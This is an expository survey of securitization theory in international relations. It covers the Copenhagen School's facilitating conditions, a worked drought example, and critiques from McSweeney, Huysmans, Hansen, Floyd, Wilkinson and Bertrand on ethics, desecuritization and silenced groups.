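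Floyd also objects that scholars should not set the threshold. If security is whatever political actors make of it, a scholar cannot tell them that they have failed to do it properly. Floyd credits this point to Felix Ciută and offers a definition meant to respect it. Under this definition, securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or someone under the actor's instructions then changes their behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by reference to the threat. No audience has to approve, and the threat need not be existential. The definition is easy to apply but very broad. A health minister who calls obesity a threat, pays for a school sports programme and cites obesity as the reason appears to meet it. The 1998 book was meant to solve this problem of breadth, and Wæver made a similar point in reply to another critic in 2011, asking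 how anyone who gives up the fixed form can still tell which practices are security.

### The three facilitating conditions

Buzan and colleagues list three facilitating conditions to explain why some moves succeed and others do not. One is internal to the speech act, and the other two concern its setting.

The internal condition is that the speaker follows the grammar of security, a plot with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. The threat is the reason to put the issue before all others, since nothing else will matter if the referent object does not survive. The point of no return is the reason not to wait for the usual procedures. The way out gives the audience a reason to hand over power, which would be pointless if the cause were already lost. The speaker doesn't have to use the word "security", and each sector has its own dialect, with talk of identity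 in the societal sector and of sustainability in the environmental one.

The second condition is the speaker's position of authority, which can come from office but does not have to. The book defines it as a relationship between speaker and audience that affects how likely the audience is to accept the claim. Some people are "generally accepted voices of security", while others find it much harder to get an audience to listen. Stritzel thinks this definition is too narrow because it considers the relationship only at the moment of the attempt. A long history between a speaker and an audience may mean that certain moves never take place.

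The third condition concerns the alleged threat. A speaker can convince people of a danger more easily by pointing to something they generally consider threatening, such as tanks, hostile sentiments or polluted water, although none of these makes securitization necessary.

The third condition is awkward for a theory that studies how people present threats and leaves aside whether the threats are real. Stritzel observes that it reads as if material objects had causal force regardless of what anyone said about them. Wæver called this part of the theory "highly sensitive" because it could bring objectivism back, and in 2003 he explained that the condition refers to features historically associated with threats. On this version, tanks on the border help a speaker because people have learned to fear tanks. This removes the inconsistency but makes the third condition another fact about the audience.

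### Facilitating conditions and felicity conditions

Buzan and colleagues present their conditions as derived from Austin's. They describe them as the conditions under which the speech act works, as opposed to misfiring or being abused, which are Austin's own terms for failure. The two lists roughly correspond.

| Austin's condition | Nearest counterpart in the 1998 framework |
|---|---|
| A1: an accepted procedure | The grammar of security, as a form that audiences recognise |
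| A2: the right people and circumstances | The speaker's authority and, more loosely, the features of the alleged threat |
| B1: correct performance | Telling the plot properly |
| B2: complete performance | The audience's acceptance, which is part of the definition of securitization and not a facilitating condition |
| C1 and C2: sincerity and later conduct | None |

But Austin's A and B conditions define the act, whereas facilitating conditions affect only its odds of success. It would be odd to say that an unauthorised ship-naming was merely less likely to succeed. With securitization, a speaker without standing may still persuade an audience, and a speaker with every advantage may fail. Vuori accordingly treats felicity conditions as potentially necessary or sufficient, and facilitating conditions as features of the situation in which someone speaks. As part of a larger repair of the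 theory, Vuori has proposed calling facilitating conditions "facilitation and impediment factors".

Wæver wanted the looser kind of condition because, if authority were a strict requirement, only people who already held it could securitize anything, and the theory could not explain an outsider who succeeds. The book says that a speech act is interesting because of its "insurrecting potential to break the ordinary", and sometimes the speaker acquires authority by speaking successfully.

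The grammar of security seems to be only partly a felicity condition. By the book's own definition, a speaker who never claims that something faces an existential threat has not made even a weak securitizing move, so that part of the grammar is a felicity condition, whatever the book calls it. The point of no return and the way out look more like aids to persuasion, since a speaker can leave one of them vague and still make a recognisable claim about survival.

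### Securitization without drama

When a threat persists or keeps returning, the response to it can develop into permanent organisations, budgets and procedures. Buzan and colleagues call this institutionalized securitization. It is most common in the military sector, where states have faced the possibility of invasion for centuries. An official asking for defence money does not have to argue that the country must survive, because the word "defence" already implies it. The word "dikes" carries the same implication in the Netherlands, where much of the land lies below sea level.

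From the outside, this can look like ordinary administration until somebody asks why the dikes should have first call on public money. The routine answers about engineering and budgets will rest on an argument about survival, probably delivered with some irritation because everyone is supposed to know it. Somebody won that argument long ago, and the dikes have kept their priority since.

The dike example also shows a change from Wæver's earlier model of security as war. Unlike an enemy in war, the sea has no will to impose on the Dutch and cannot recognise their sovereignty if they hold out. In the 1998 framework, a threat to survival is enough, whether or not there is an adversary.

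Without institutionalized securitization, the theory would not cover most of what defence ministries do. But the concept also makes the theory harder to test. A researcher who finds no dramatic speech may conclude either that nobody has securitized the issue or that somebody did so decades earlier, and only historical work can show which is right.

### A worked case

Suppose a country is in the third year of a drought. At first only the water company's engineers follow the level of the capital's reservoir, and the issue is non-politicized. Then newspapers report on the shortage, Parliament argues about water prices, a hosepipe ban and the cost of a pipeline, and the issue becomes politicized. The government wants to use the private wells in a nearby farming valley, but the law requires four months of compensation hearings first.

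The prime minister tells parliament that the reservoir will be empty in seventy days. Once the mains lose pressure, she says, the hospitals will close, two million people will have to leave, and the country will no longer have a working capital. The hearings would not finish before the water runs out, but if parliament suspends them and lets the army run the wells, the city can hold out until the winter rains.

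The prime minister is the securitizing actor and the capital is the referent object. Parliament is the relevant audience because only it can lift the rule. The farmers' association is a functional actor in the book's sense, since its members' pumping affects the supply and its lobbying affects the politics. Floyd, however, might say that the association is simply part of the threat. The speech is a securitizing move. If parliament accepts that the capital's survival is at stake and votes for the suspension, the issue is securitized.

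Suppose it rains heavily that same night and no soldier touches a well. By the definition on page 25, the drought was still securitized, because for a few hours the government had a right it had lacked the day before. But on a strict reading of page 26, an essential component of securitization is missing.

The conditions can be made to fail one at a time, starting with the grammar. If the prime minister says that the drought will cost the economy two per cent of its output this year, she is making a serious argument for spending money, but she has not claimed that anything will cease to exist, so there is no securitizing move to accept or reject. In two other cases she makes the move but weakens it. If she speaks of the city's survival but gives no date, members of parliament will ask why the hearings cannot go ahead. If she says that the city will run dry whatever anyone does, they may start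 planning an evacuation, but they have no reason to give her the wells.

Now suppose a junior engineer at the water company, who has the same figures, posts the same speech online. Most likely nothing happens. But if the engineer predicted the previous drought when the ministry had denied it, a newspaper may print the warning and parliament may act on it. The prime minister may lack the relevant authority despite holding the highest office in the country, if she has already declared two emergencies that turned out to be nothing. Neither result would make sense if this authority worked like the right to name a ship.

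The third condition concerns the danger itself. An empty reservoir is easy to fear, especially for people who remember standing in line for water as children. In a variation of the example, the reservoir is full, but a colourless industrial chemical is building up in it and will make the water unfit to drink in seventy days. The prime minister follows the same grammar and has the same standing, and the city would be no better off than in the drought. But nobody in parliament has ever been afraid of this chemical, so they refer the matter to a committee. A speaker could try to overcome this by comparing the chemical to a poison that people do know.

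A securitizing move can fail even when all three conditions hold. The government's majority may depend on members from the farming valley, who believe the prime minister's claims about the reservoir but still vote to keep the hearings. She has then made a securitizing move without securitizing the issue. She has also lost some of her credibility, a risk Wæver warned of in 1995.

The speaker's sincerity makes no difference. Suppose she thinks the city could manage without the wells and wants them for a friend who owns a bottling plant. If parliament believes her, the securitization is still complete, just as an insincere promise is still binding. An opponent who later exposes her motive may get the decision reversed, but the securitization will still have happened.

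Twenty years and several droughts later, the country has a permanent water authority with the power to take over wells. An official signs an order and the pumps start, without anyone having made a speech.

### The utterance and the process

The book gives more than one answer to whether the speech act in this example was the prime minister's statement or parliament's agreement. Stritzel found the difficulty on a single page, again page 26, where Buzan and colleagues write of securitization as a speech act in which "it is the utterance itself that is the act". But they also say that the analyst's task is to understand "the processes of constructing a shared understanding" of what counts as a threat. Stritzel complains that they move between the two as if "process" and "utterance" meant the same thing. The same page also describes a third candidate, the violation of rules, as the security act.

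Stritzel thinks the utterance and the social process are so different that each could be the centre of its own theory, and he builds his around the process. If the utterance has force of its own, the prime minister changes the situation by speaking, and it is hard to give the audience a role. If securitization is a process of reaching a shared understanding, her speech is one event among many, and it is no longer clear why the whole process should be called a speech act.

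Austin wrote that the utterance is usually "the leading incident" in performing an act, but hardly ever the only thing necessary, and that very often other people also have to do something, as the taker of a bet does. It is therefore consistent to say that the prime minister securitizes the drought *in* speaking and that she has not done so until parliament accepts.

That works as long as acceptance resembles taking a bet, which a listener does with a word at an identifiable moment. A parliamentary vote fits this description, but people often come to believe in a threat gradually. The members may have been worrying about the reservoir for months because of newspaper photographs, letters from constituents and the state of their own gardens, and most of them may have made up their minds before the prime minister speaks.

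## From 1996: whether securitizing can be right, and what the analyst answers for

By the 1998 definition, the prime minister in the drought example securitizes the reservoir once parliament accepts her claim. The definition doesn't show whether she was right to do so. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wanted to understand how security actors operate and left it to others to judge them. But critics had been raising the moral question since 1996, first about the School's work on identity. Some asked what grounds the theory gave for objecting to a politician who securitizes immigration, and others suspected that it was helping that politician.

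### The dispute over identity

In *Identity and security*, Bill McSweeney (1996) objected to the 1993 book in which Wæver, Buzan and their colleagues developed the idea of societal security. The book defined a society by its members' sense of who they are, and treated society as a reality that cannot be reduced to individuals. McSweeney argued that this makes identity an object that already exists for researchers to find. In his view, people and interest groups are always negotiating identity. He saw being Danish or Irish as the result of a political process, which a scholar should explain before asking what threatens the result.

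This affects how scholars explain conflicts. If identity comes first, a threat to it can cause a security problem. McSweeney thought the reverse was just as likely, and that people in Northern Ireland or the former Yugoslavia might have separate identities because of the security problem. He found that Håkan Wiberg's chapter on Yugoslavia in the book hardly mentioned identity before the conclusion, where Wiberg declared that the conflict was really about identity and the state. The chapter touched on economic deprivation among urban workers but did not show how anyone constructed the identities.

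McSweeney's moral objection went further. Observers can in principle check a fear of attack against the facts, but no facts settle who "we" are. He imagined that Jean-Marie Le Pen, then leader of the French far right, had built a majority around racism and that opinion polls confirmed it. Wæver and his colleagues had said that one can tell only in hindsight which speakers a society backs. In this case, observers looking back would learn only that racism had become popular.

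McSweeney compared settling a dispute over identity to judging whether someone is free. A contented slave may feel freer than a frustrated professor, but nobody accepts the feeling as the test, because the concept of freedom depends on some idea of what human beings need. Settling a dispute over identity, he thought, likewise requires a moral decision about who people want to be, within the limits set by their history. A theory with no criteria for that decision leaves it to the state or to the most powerful interests. McSweeney warned that European governments might one day cite the book to support tougher migration policies.

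Buzan and Wæver replied in 1997 with "Slippery? Contradictory? Sociologically Untenable?", a title made from the accusations against them. They agreed that people construct identities, and described securitization as "constructivist all the way down", but they argued that identities can become very stable once constructed. A nation may take generations to form and then change so slowly that a researcher can treat it as fixed while explaining one event, such as the Danish vote against the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. McSweeney repeated in 1998 that their concept of identity was objectivist.

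Theiler (2003), in *Societal security and social psychology*, separated two charges that the exchange had treated as one. The first is that the School treats nations as natural and timeless. Theiler thought the 1997 reply dealt with this, since the School had always said that nations are social products and needed them to be stable only for the period under study. The second is that the School treats a society as an agent that has preferences and acts on them. This was harder to refute, because Wæver and his colleagues had called society a "social agent" and admitted that they were going against sociological orthodoxy. Theiler's solution was to borrow from social psychology, which can explain why individuals want to protect their group's boundaries without assuming that the group itself has preferences.

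The 1998 framework answers the charge about agency better than the 1997 reply did. If the nation is the referent object and a politician is the securitizing actor, the nation does not have to act. But the framework does not answer McSweeney's moral objection. A researcher can show exactly how Le Pen securitized French identity and still have no grounds within the theory for calling it wrong.

### The analyst's dilemma

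Jef Huysmans, a Belgian scholar of security, raised a problem for researchers who don't want to support anyone's securitization. If speaking about security does more than describe a situation, writing about it may too. Even a critical book on migration as a security issue links the two again and may make the connection seem more natural. Charrett (2009), in *A Critical Application of Securitization Theory*, quotes Huysmans's conclusion that "speaking and writing about security is never innocent".

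The dilemma is sharpest for people who accept the theory. A researcher who thinks that speakers help to create threats has to ask whether she is doing the same in her own reports, a worry she wouldn't have if she thought threats were simply facts. She can't easily escape by keeping quiet, because that would leave only politicians talking about migration and security.

The Swedish political scientist Johan Eriksson made a related criticism of the School in "Observers or Advocates?" (1999). Its members presented themselves as observers of other people's securitizing moves, but they had also argued for a wider security agenda and divided it into sectors. Eriksson argued that a scholar who sets up an environmental or societal sector of security is advocating that people think of the environment and identity as security issues, and has to accept political responsibility for doing so.

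In 1998 the School had tried to separate the analyst's role from the securitizing actor's. The analyst was only to ask whether an actor's claim meets the criteria for securitization. On this view, the sectors are a way to sort the claims that actors already make. Wæver's reply to Eriksson, *Securitizing Sectors?* (1999), still left the analyst with responsibility. He argued that, under the theory, scholars, officials and activists all face the same ethical question of why they call something a security issue and what follows from doing so or not doing so.

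Austin's distinctions help show how much of the charge survives. A scholar who writes that a minister called migrants a threat to the nation has reported a securitizing move without making one, because she claims no emergency and asks for no special powers. But her book can still have perlocutionary effects, such as making readers more afraid of migrants, whatever she intended. Derrida's argument about repetition weakens this defense further, since a quoted formula is still the same formula and can be taken out of the quotation, as a newspaper might do by cutting "the minister said" and keeping the rest.

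How often this happens is an empirical question that Huysmans's argument does not settle. Most academic articles reach few voters. The risk seems greater when the scholar also advises a ministry or appears on television as a security expert, because an audience may then take a description as a warning. Charrett thinks responsibility alone is not enough, and wants analysts to examine how some people gained the power to define security and to look for approaches that those people exclude. This gives researchers a way to respond to the dilemma, although they would still be writing about security.

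### Schmitt on security, Arendt on politics

In "Words, Images, Enemies" (2003), the international relations theorist Michael C. Williams traced the theory's picture of security to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt held that a political community depends on distinguishing friends from enemies. A religious or economic dispute becomes political, in his sense, when it is intense enough to divide people into groups that might fight.

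For Schmitt, any subject can become political if it divides people deeply enough, just as for the Copenhagen School any subject can become a matter of security. Schmitt's sovereign, who decides on the exception, resembles a securitizing actor with permission to break ordinary rules.

The likeness to Schmitt worried critics because he had used these ideas against liberal democracy. A theory that shares them and has no standard for judging claims of emergency might have to treat fascist or racist politics as just another speech act. Williams took this charge seriously but thought the theory offered a response, because a securitizing actor, unlike Schmitt's sovereign, has to persuade an audience that can ask for reasons.

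Here Williams drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied what speakers commit themselves to when they try to convince others by argument. Someone who calls immigration a threat to the nation implies that the claim is true, that the proposed response is right, and that she means what she says. Listeners can challenge each point by asking for figures, objecting that the measures are unjust, or showing that she privately thinks the danger is small. Richard Wyn Jones, a Welsh scholar of critical security studies, had made a similar proposal in 1999.

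Williams conceded that nothing guarantees such a debate. Charrett adds that the people with most reason to object may have no part in it, since migrants are not usually invited to discuss their own securitization. Hansen argues that when people accept a securitization, they may also be giving the government the right to keep information from them, so they may later lack the facts they would need to withdraw their agreement. Open argument can therefore help prevent a bad securitization, but it is less reliable for ending one.

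Wæver does not deny that his account of security owes a debt to Schmitt, but says his idea of politics is Arendt's. Arendt saw politics as debate and action among equals, while Schmitt saw it as a struggle with an enemy. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde likewise wrote that "politics cannot be reduced to the friend-enemy distinction". On this reading, the theory borrows Schmitt's account of the emergency to show what people give up when they enter one.

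Hansen supports this with Derrida's argument about pairs of terms in which one seems primary and the other a supplement. A supplement to a dictionary depends on the dictionary, but it also shows that the dictionary was incomplete. Desecuritization looks secondary because even its name comes from securitization. But if every issue were an emergency, there would be no normal politics for a securitizing actor to break away from. The theory therefore needs a conception of ordinary politics from the start.

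This shows that the theory doesn't rely only on Schmitt's idea of politics, but it doesn't show why Arendt's is better. The comparison with Schmitt is also more accurate about exceptions than about enemies, since in the 1998 framework the sea can threaten the Netherlands without being anyone's enemy. Didier Bigo argues that by defining security as exceptional action beyond ordinary rules, the School accepts what security professionals like to say about their own work. If he is right, even a scholar who prefers Arendt's idea of politics teaches readers that real threats call for emergency powers.

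### Desecuritization as a goal

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called desecuritization the best long-range option, but they said much less about it than about securitization. Huysmans thought their preference was technical, aimed at managing problems more efficiently. Wæver had written that handling problems outside security would be more "effective". Hansen answers that the Danish word *effektiv* can also suggest "enabling". Wæver's work on détente is stronger evidence against Huysmans's reading, since he wanted to give Eastern European dissidents more room and described himself at the time as a peace activist.

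In "Security and the Democratic Scene" (2004), Claudia Aradau argued that securitization is at odds with democracy because it speeds up decisions that people should have time to contest, and because it sets some people apart as dangerous. On this view, returning an issue to "normal" politics may not be enough, since normal politics can also exclude people. Aradau wanted desecuritization to serve emancipation, by which she meant that people excluded in the name of security could claim equality on terms that apply to everyone.

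Her example was the trafficking of women for sex. Governments treat these women as illegal migrants who may need deporting, and campaigners often answer by calling them victims who need rescuing. Aradau proposed speaking of them as workers, who can make the same claims about pay and conditions as other workers. Hansen sees a resemblance to Wæver's use of détente, because both try to change the terms of discussion and so open political space for people whom security policy threatens. The School itself avoids the word "emancipation", and Wæver has never tied desecuritization to a particular political programme.

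Andreas Behnke replied to Aradau in 2006 that there is "no way out". Following Schmitt, he held that a political community needs an enemy to know what it is. A particular threat may lose its hold on people's imaginations, but another will take its place. If Behnke is right, emancipation from security is impossible and people can only choose between threats.

In a 2012 article, Hansen helped clarify this dispute by comparing what scholars had called desecuritization in their case studies. She found four forms, which differ in whether the conflict ends and in what happens to public debate afterwards.

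The oldest is change through stabilisation, in which the larger conflict remains, as it did during détente. Hansen suggests that the position of Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries may be a later case. The European Union encouraged governments seeking membership to settle minority questions peacefully, and the issue largely disappeared from security debate. But tension with Slovakia returned in early 2011, after Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad. This suggests that the calm had depended on both sides continuing to accommodate each other. The moral difficulty with this form is its conservatism, since reassuring a government also helps it stay in power.

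In replacement, one issue leaves the security agenda as another enters it. Bülent Aras and Rabia Karakaya Polat found that Turkey desecuritized its relations with Syria and Iran while other issues, such as northern Iraq, were becoming securitized. This case does not prove Behnke's thesis that replacement must happen everywhere. Hansen treats that thesis as a basic view of politics that no case can test. She also thinks it matters what the new threat is. Wæver has argued that Europe defines itself against its own history of war, and people who fear returning to that past have less reason to attack their neighbours.

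Rearticulation goes furthest, because it offers a political solution to the grievances behind the original securitization. In a 1987 speech at Murmansk, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed moving a range of non-military Arctic issues from national security into normal politics, as part of a wider effort to recast relations with the West. Another case is the border between Denmark and Germany, which was fought over in 1848–50 and 1864. A referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side turned the border into an ordinary political issue, and today it is hardly an issue at all. Neither process depended on persuasion alone, since the Soviet economy was failing and Germany had just lost a world war. Even a settlement that looks final can fail if someone finds it useful to revive the old grievances.

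The fourth form, silencing, removes an issue or a group from security without giving it a place in politics. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid organisations and their local partners feared that former fighters would restart the conflict, so they paid for programmes to return the fighters to civilian life. Megan MacKenzie found that these organisations classed women who had fought as abductees, camp followers and sex slaves, which cut the women off from much of the support that the men received for being regarded as dangerous.

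It isn't obvious that this counts as desecuritization. The School's definition requires an issue to move into ordinary political bargaining, and the women's situation did not. If every subject that nobody treats as a threat counted as desecuritized, the term would cover almost everything. Hansen answers that these women had belonged to a securitized category, combatants, during the war, and that others then removed them from it. This seems a good reason to call the case a move out of security, but it also means that such a move is not good in itself.

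Silence can be dangerous even when it looks prudent. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV appearing in a society that has treated people with the virus as a danger. Health officials might prefer to manage the disease as a technical matter, because a public debate could revive the fear and put funding at risk. But silence can also leave a subject open to exploitation. In communist Yugoslavia, for example, people could not openly discuss the massacres that Serbs and Croats had committed during the Second World War. When nationalists took up the subject in the late 1980s, they were able to use it to rally an audience.

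### Just securitization

If desecuritization can be harmful, securitization may sometimes be right. During the 2000s and 2010s, scholars argued over whether security is a good thing. According to the international relations scholar Jonna Nyman, they used "positive" and "negative" security in different and sometimes contradictory ways. The Copenhagen School tended to see security as a failure of ordinary politics. The Welsh School, a group of critical scholars that included Wyn Jones, equated individuals' security with their emancipation. In 2007 Rita Floyd proposed judging each case by its consequences. Charrett objects that security elites can ignore such judgements, which is true, but they can ignore any moral argument.

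Floyd later turned from consequences alone to the just war tradition, which sets conditions for starting, fighting and ending a war. In 2011 she proposed three conditions for a just securitization: the existential threat is objective, the referent object is morally legitimate, and the response is appropriate to the threat. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) expanded these into a full theory. Because Floyd counts a securitization as successful only when somebody acts on it, she judges the government's conduct as well as its declaration. The table applies a condensed version of her criteria to the drought.

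| Stage | Criterion | In the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | There is an objective existential threat | The reservoir really will run dry in seventy days |
| Starting | The referent object is morally justifiable because it meets basic human needs | The capital gives two million people homes, work and hospitals |
| Starting | The actor sincerely intends to protect that object | The prime minister wants the wells for the city |
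| Starting | The expected good outweighs the expected harm | Saving the city matters more than one season's crops in the valley |
| Starting | Securitization has a better chance of success than the alternatives | Rationing alone would not last until the winter rains |
| Conduct | The measures address only the threat that justified them | Soldiers pump water and do not arrest the government's critics |
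| Conduct | They cause as little harm as possible | Engineers spare the wells that the valley's villages drink from |
| Conduct | Those who carry them out respect relevant human rights | Farmers who protest keep their right to a fair trial |
| Ending | The measures end once the threat has passed, ideally with a public announcement | The government returns the wells when the reservoir refills |
| Ending | The actor takes steps to prevent a new securitization | It compensates the farmers and builds a pipeline |

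Floyd's criteria distinguish cases that the 1998 framework treats alike. If the prime minister wants the wells for her friend's bottling plant, she has still securitized the drought, but for Floyd she has done so unjustly. The two views are compatible because Floyd is judging a move that the 1998 framework only identifies. To Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the permanent water authority is an institutionalized securitization. Floyd's criteria for ending securitization raise the further question of why an official can still take over wells when the reservoir is full.

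Floyd requires the threat to be objective because an audience can accept a securitization that is unjust. Suppose a well-meaning speaker and a majority of the public sincerely believe that a harmless minority is about to destroy the nation, and the nation may be worth protecting. If belief were enough, they would have a just cause for emergency measures against the minority. The only way to deny that they have one is to say they are wrong about the danger. When people are said to intend harm, Floyd looks at whether they have both the intention and the means, but intention is irrelevant to a threat such as drought.

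Floyd's second criterion is also a reply to McSweeney's 1996 complaint that the School could not arbitrate between claims. It excludes a collective identity that exists by denying other people their basic needs, however many voters support it.

According to Hansen, Wæver denies that anyone can derive the choice to securitize from the objective status of a threat, or from universal principles about subjects such as terrorism or immigration. Following Arendt and the realist Hans Morgenthau, he sees each political situation as unique and requiring a choice whose consequences nobody can fully predict. A politician who points to a list of criteria can pretend that the decision simply followed from them. A scholar who certifies the threat as real becomes another security expert with a claim to authority.

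Floyd can agree with Wæver that security depends on what actors do, because in her theory a danger becomes a security issue only when someone treats it as one. She adds that the danger itself may exist whether or not anyone acts. Theiler suspects that most members of the School would accept this about the Nazi threat to Jews, though they hesitate to say so. Wæver's own argument for securitizing "Europe" in the 1990s also depended on war being a real possibility.

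The harder problem for Floyd is how anyone can know whether a threat is real. Wolfers doubted in 1952 that danger could be assessed objectively in advance, and Floyd's criteria do not make this easier. Suppose the reservoir's gauge is faulty and there is water for another year. The prime minister acted sincerely on the best evidence she had, and few people would blame her, but on a strict reading she had no just cause. If just cause depended on her evidence instead, the theory would be easier to follow at the time, but some emergencies would count as just even though there was no threat. For politicians, the criteria may work best as questions they have to answer in public, which is close to what Wæver asked for in 1999.

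In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd argues that securitization can be morally required as well as permitted. If a government may take exceptional measures to save people and nothing less will do, it seems odd to say it is free to let them die. But a duty needs a stronger justification than a permission. Floyd holds that a government may securitize before it has tried every alternative, but is obliged to only as a last resort. The duty can also give way to other moral considerations, such as the burden on those who would have to act. It can extend beyond a government's own population, so when a state cannot or will not protect its people, other states or international organisations may have to.

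In the drought, a prime minister who thought rationing might still save the city could be entitled but not obliged to take the wells. Once rationing had failed, she would probably be obliged to take them. But parliament might refuse, as it does when members from the valley vote to keep the hearings. Under the 1998 definition, she cannot securitize the drought unless the audience accepts, so she would have a duty she could not fulfil on her own. Floyd's definition avoids this problem by leaving the audience out, but it allows a securitization to be just even when the elected parliament has rejected it.

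## From 2000: people who cannot speak security, and the charge of racism

In every version of the drought example, somebody can name the danger at little personal risk. If parliament rejects the prime minister's claim, she loses only some credibility. In "The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma" (2000), Lene Hansen asked how the theory can deal with people who put themselves in greater danger by speaking. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's tale of a mermaid who trades her voice for human legs and then cannot tell the prince that she saved him from drowning.

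### Security as silence

Hansen's main case was honour killing in Pakistan. In an honour killing, relatives kill a woman because they think she has disgraced the family, for example by having a relationship or asking for a divorce. A woman who fears this can go to the police, but that makes the alleged disgrace public and may give her relatives a stronger motive. The law at the time added to the danger, because under a 1979 ordinance a woman who reported a rape and could not prove it risked prosecution for sex outside marriage.

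Samia Sarwar, who wanted to divorce a violent husband against her parents' wishes, did speak. She went to lawyers in Lahore, and in April 1999 she agreed to meet her mother at their office. A man who had come with her mother shot her dead. That August, Pakistan's Senate declined to condemn the killing.

Hansen uses the term "security as silence" for the problem of a person who faces a threat but cannot voice it, or would make it worse by doing so. The person then makes no securitizing move, so a researcher looking for such moves will find nothing to study.

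Hansen calls a related problem "subsuming security". Referent objects are usually collectives such as nations, and women rarely appear as a separate group because their gender is bound up with their nationality, religion and family. When someone speaks of a threat to women, people therefore tend to treat it as a threat to something else. In an article on the Bosnian war, Hansen examined how mass rape could count as a security problem when people understood it as an attack on the nation. That understanding drew attention to the crime but away from the women as women.

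The 1998 book also separates international security, which concerns the survival of collectives, from social security, which mostly concerns individuals. Honour killings seem to fall on the individual side, since the victim is one woman. Hansen objected that the killers act on rules that a whole community applies to women, so the threat is collective even when only one woman is killed.

One possible defence of the theory is that it describes power accurately. Nicole Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia, observed that women there had almost no voice and had not got trafficking onto the security agenda, while terrorism and drugs got most of the attention. Jackson considered this the reality, "even if it is to be condemned". Monika Barthwal-Datta drew the opposite lesson from Bangladesh, where the threat was misgovernance. A theory that relies on speakers with political authority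 will miss threats they do not mention, and a government has little reason to call itself a danger.

Whether the silence is a flaw depends on the research question. The absence of women's claims is a finding for a researcher studying which threats governments act on, but the theory can mislead one who wants to know who is insecure. Sarwar, for example, was not insecure by Wæver's 1995 definition, which left it to elites to declare what counts as a security problem.

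### Claims without words

Hansen's remedy was to study bodies as well as speech. She drew on the American philosopher Judith Butler, who holds that people produce gender through repeated acts, many of them bodily. People who cannot get others to listen sometimes use their bodies to make a claim. In 2002, asylum seekers in the Woomera detention centre in Australia sewed their lips together, which people could recognise as a protest without any text.

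Speech act theory can include bodily acts. Austin noted that people can warn, order or protest without words, and gave the example of throwing a tomato. The Copenhagen School could therefore study such acts without giving up its philosophy, as long as the audience shares a convention for understanding them.

Images are harder to fit into a theory of speech acts. Hansen says in E-International Relations' *Interview* that her work on images began with the Muhammad cartoon crisis of 2005–6. The Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* had printed twelve drawings, one of which showed the Prophet with a bomb in his turban. Some people thought this drawing depicted Islam as a threat, and others saw a comment on terrorists who invoke religion. Many Muslims saw an attack on themselves, and some Danes came to see the protests as a threat to free speech. In 2011 articles, Hansen argued that images have an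 immediate effect and cross language barriers easily but are ambiguous, so researchers need to study them together with the texts people use to interpret them.

This suggests that a picture alone can seldom securitize anything. A photograph of the empty reservoir would help the prime minister frighten parliament, but someone would still have to tell members to suspend the hearings before a certain date. Images and bodies can get people without a platform noticed, but others usually decide what those images and bodies mean.

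*How to do things with silence* (Guillaume, 2018) starts from Hansen's mermaid and criticises scholars who concentrate on the meaning behind a silence. It proposes studying what silence does, and looking at security from the position of the people with least power. A villager who says nothing when soldiers ask where her neighbour is hiding may be afraid, but she is also protecting him. A researcher can see this without treating her as someone who has failed to speak.

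### The School in Kyrgyzstan

In February and March 2005, supporters of losing candidates in Kyrgyzstan's parliamentary elections blocked roads and occupied government offices in the south. On 24 March a crowd took over the seat of government in the capital, Bishkek, and President Askar Akayev fled. In "The Copenhagen School on Tour in Kyrgyzstan" (2007), the security scholar Cai Wilkinson used these events to test whether the theory works outside Europe.

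Wilkinson argued that the School wears a "Westphalian straitjacket", a reference to the peace of 1648, which scholars conventionally treat as the start of the modern state system. The School assumes a European kind of state and a society with a fairly settled identity, either of which a speaker can defend before an audience. In Kyrgyzstan, loyalties to a region, a family or a local patron cut across these categories. Protests over particular candidates grew into a movement against the president, and the protesters changed their account of whom they were defending. They did much of this by marching and occupying buildings, which a researcher looking for speeches may overlook.

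Wilkinson saw a danger that the framework would still produce an answer. A researcher can name the opposition as the securitizing actor, the Kyrgyz people as the referent object and Akayev's rule as the threat. This tidy account makes a confused local struggle look like a European revolution.

Some of these difficulties are not peculiar to Kyrgyzstan. McSweeney had complained in 1996 that the School took identities for granted in Denmark and Ireland, and crowds also marched in Leipzig and Prague in 1989. Wilkinson's evidence therefore counts most strongly against assigning the roles too early, in any country. *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory* (Baele and Jalea 2023) found that researchers have since applied the theory to cases across the world. This shows that they can use it outside Europe, but not that it fits equally well everywhere.

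### "Can the subaltern securitize?"

Bertrand (2018) brought these objections together in *Can the subaltern securitize?* and argued that the answer is no. "Subaltern" is a term from postcolonial studies, the study of the legacy of colonial rule, and she uses it broadly for people at the margins of power. The title echoes "Can the Subaltern Speak?", a 1988 essay by the Indian literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak.

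Bertrand takes her account of silencing from the philosophers Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton, who used Austin to show that people can be silenced even while they talk. In one of their examples, a woman says "no" to refuse sex, and the man hears the word but does not recognise it as a refusal. She has performed the locutionary act but not the illocutionary one, because refusing requires uptake.

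Hornsby and Langton also describe perlocutionary frustration, in which the speaker performs the act but does not get the effect she wanted. Bertrand could not use this category unchanged, because Wæver built his theory on illocutionary acts. But Wæver, following Sbisà, also gave the audience a larger part than Austin did, since it has to agree to the claim as well as understand it. An audience can therefore block the illocutionary act itself, which Bertrand calls illocutionary frustration. The table applies her three categories to farm labourers in the drought who drink from one of the wells the army has taken over.

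| Kind of silencing | Where the act breaks down | In the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Locutionary silencing | People do not utter the words | The labourers have no residence permits and keep quiet because officials could deport them |
| Illocutionary frustration | They speak, but the audience does not listen | They write to parliament, and no member takes up the letter |
| Illocutionary disablement | The audience hears the words but does not recognise the act | They tell a hearing that they will die without the well, and the chairman records a complaint about working conditions |

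Bertrand uses Hansen's mermaid as her example of locutionary silencing. For illocutionary frustration she uses Ken Booth, a founder of the Welsh School, who criticised the theory for favouring elites. Scholars of securitization had given less attention to illocutionary disablement. Bertrand attributes it to "disabling frames", shared assumptions that determine what a certain kind of person can be taken to be saying. She adapts this idea from Butler.

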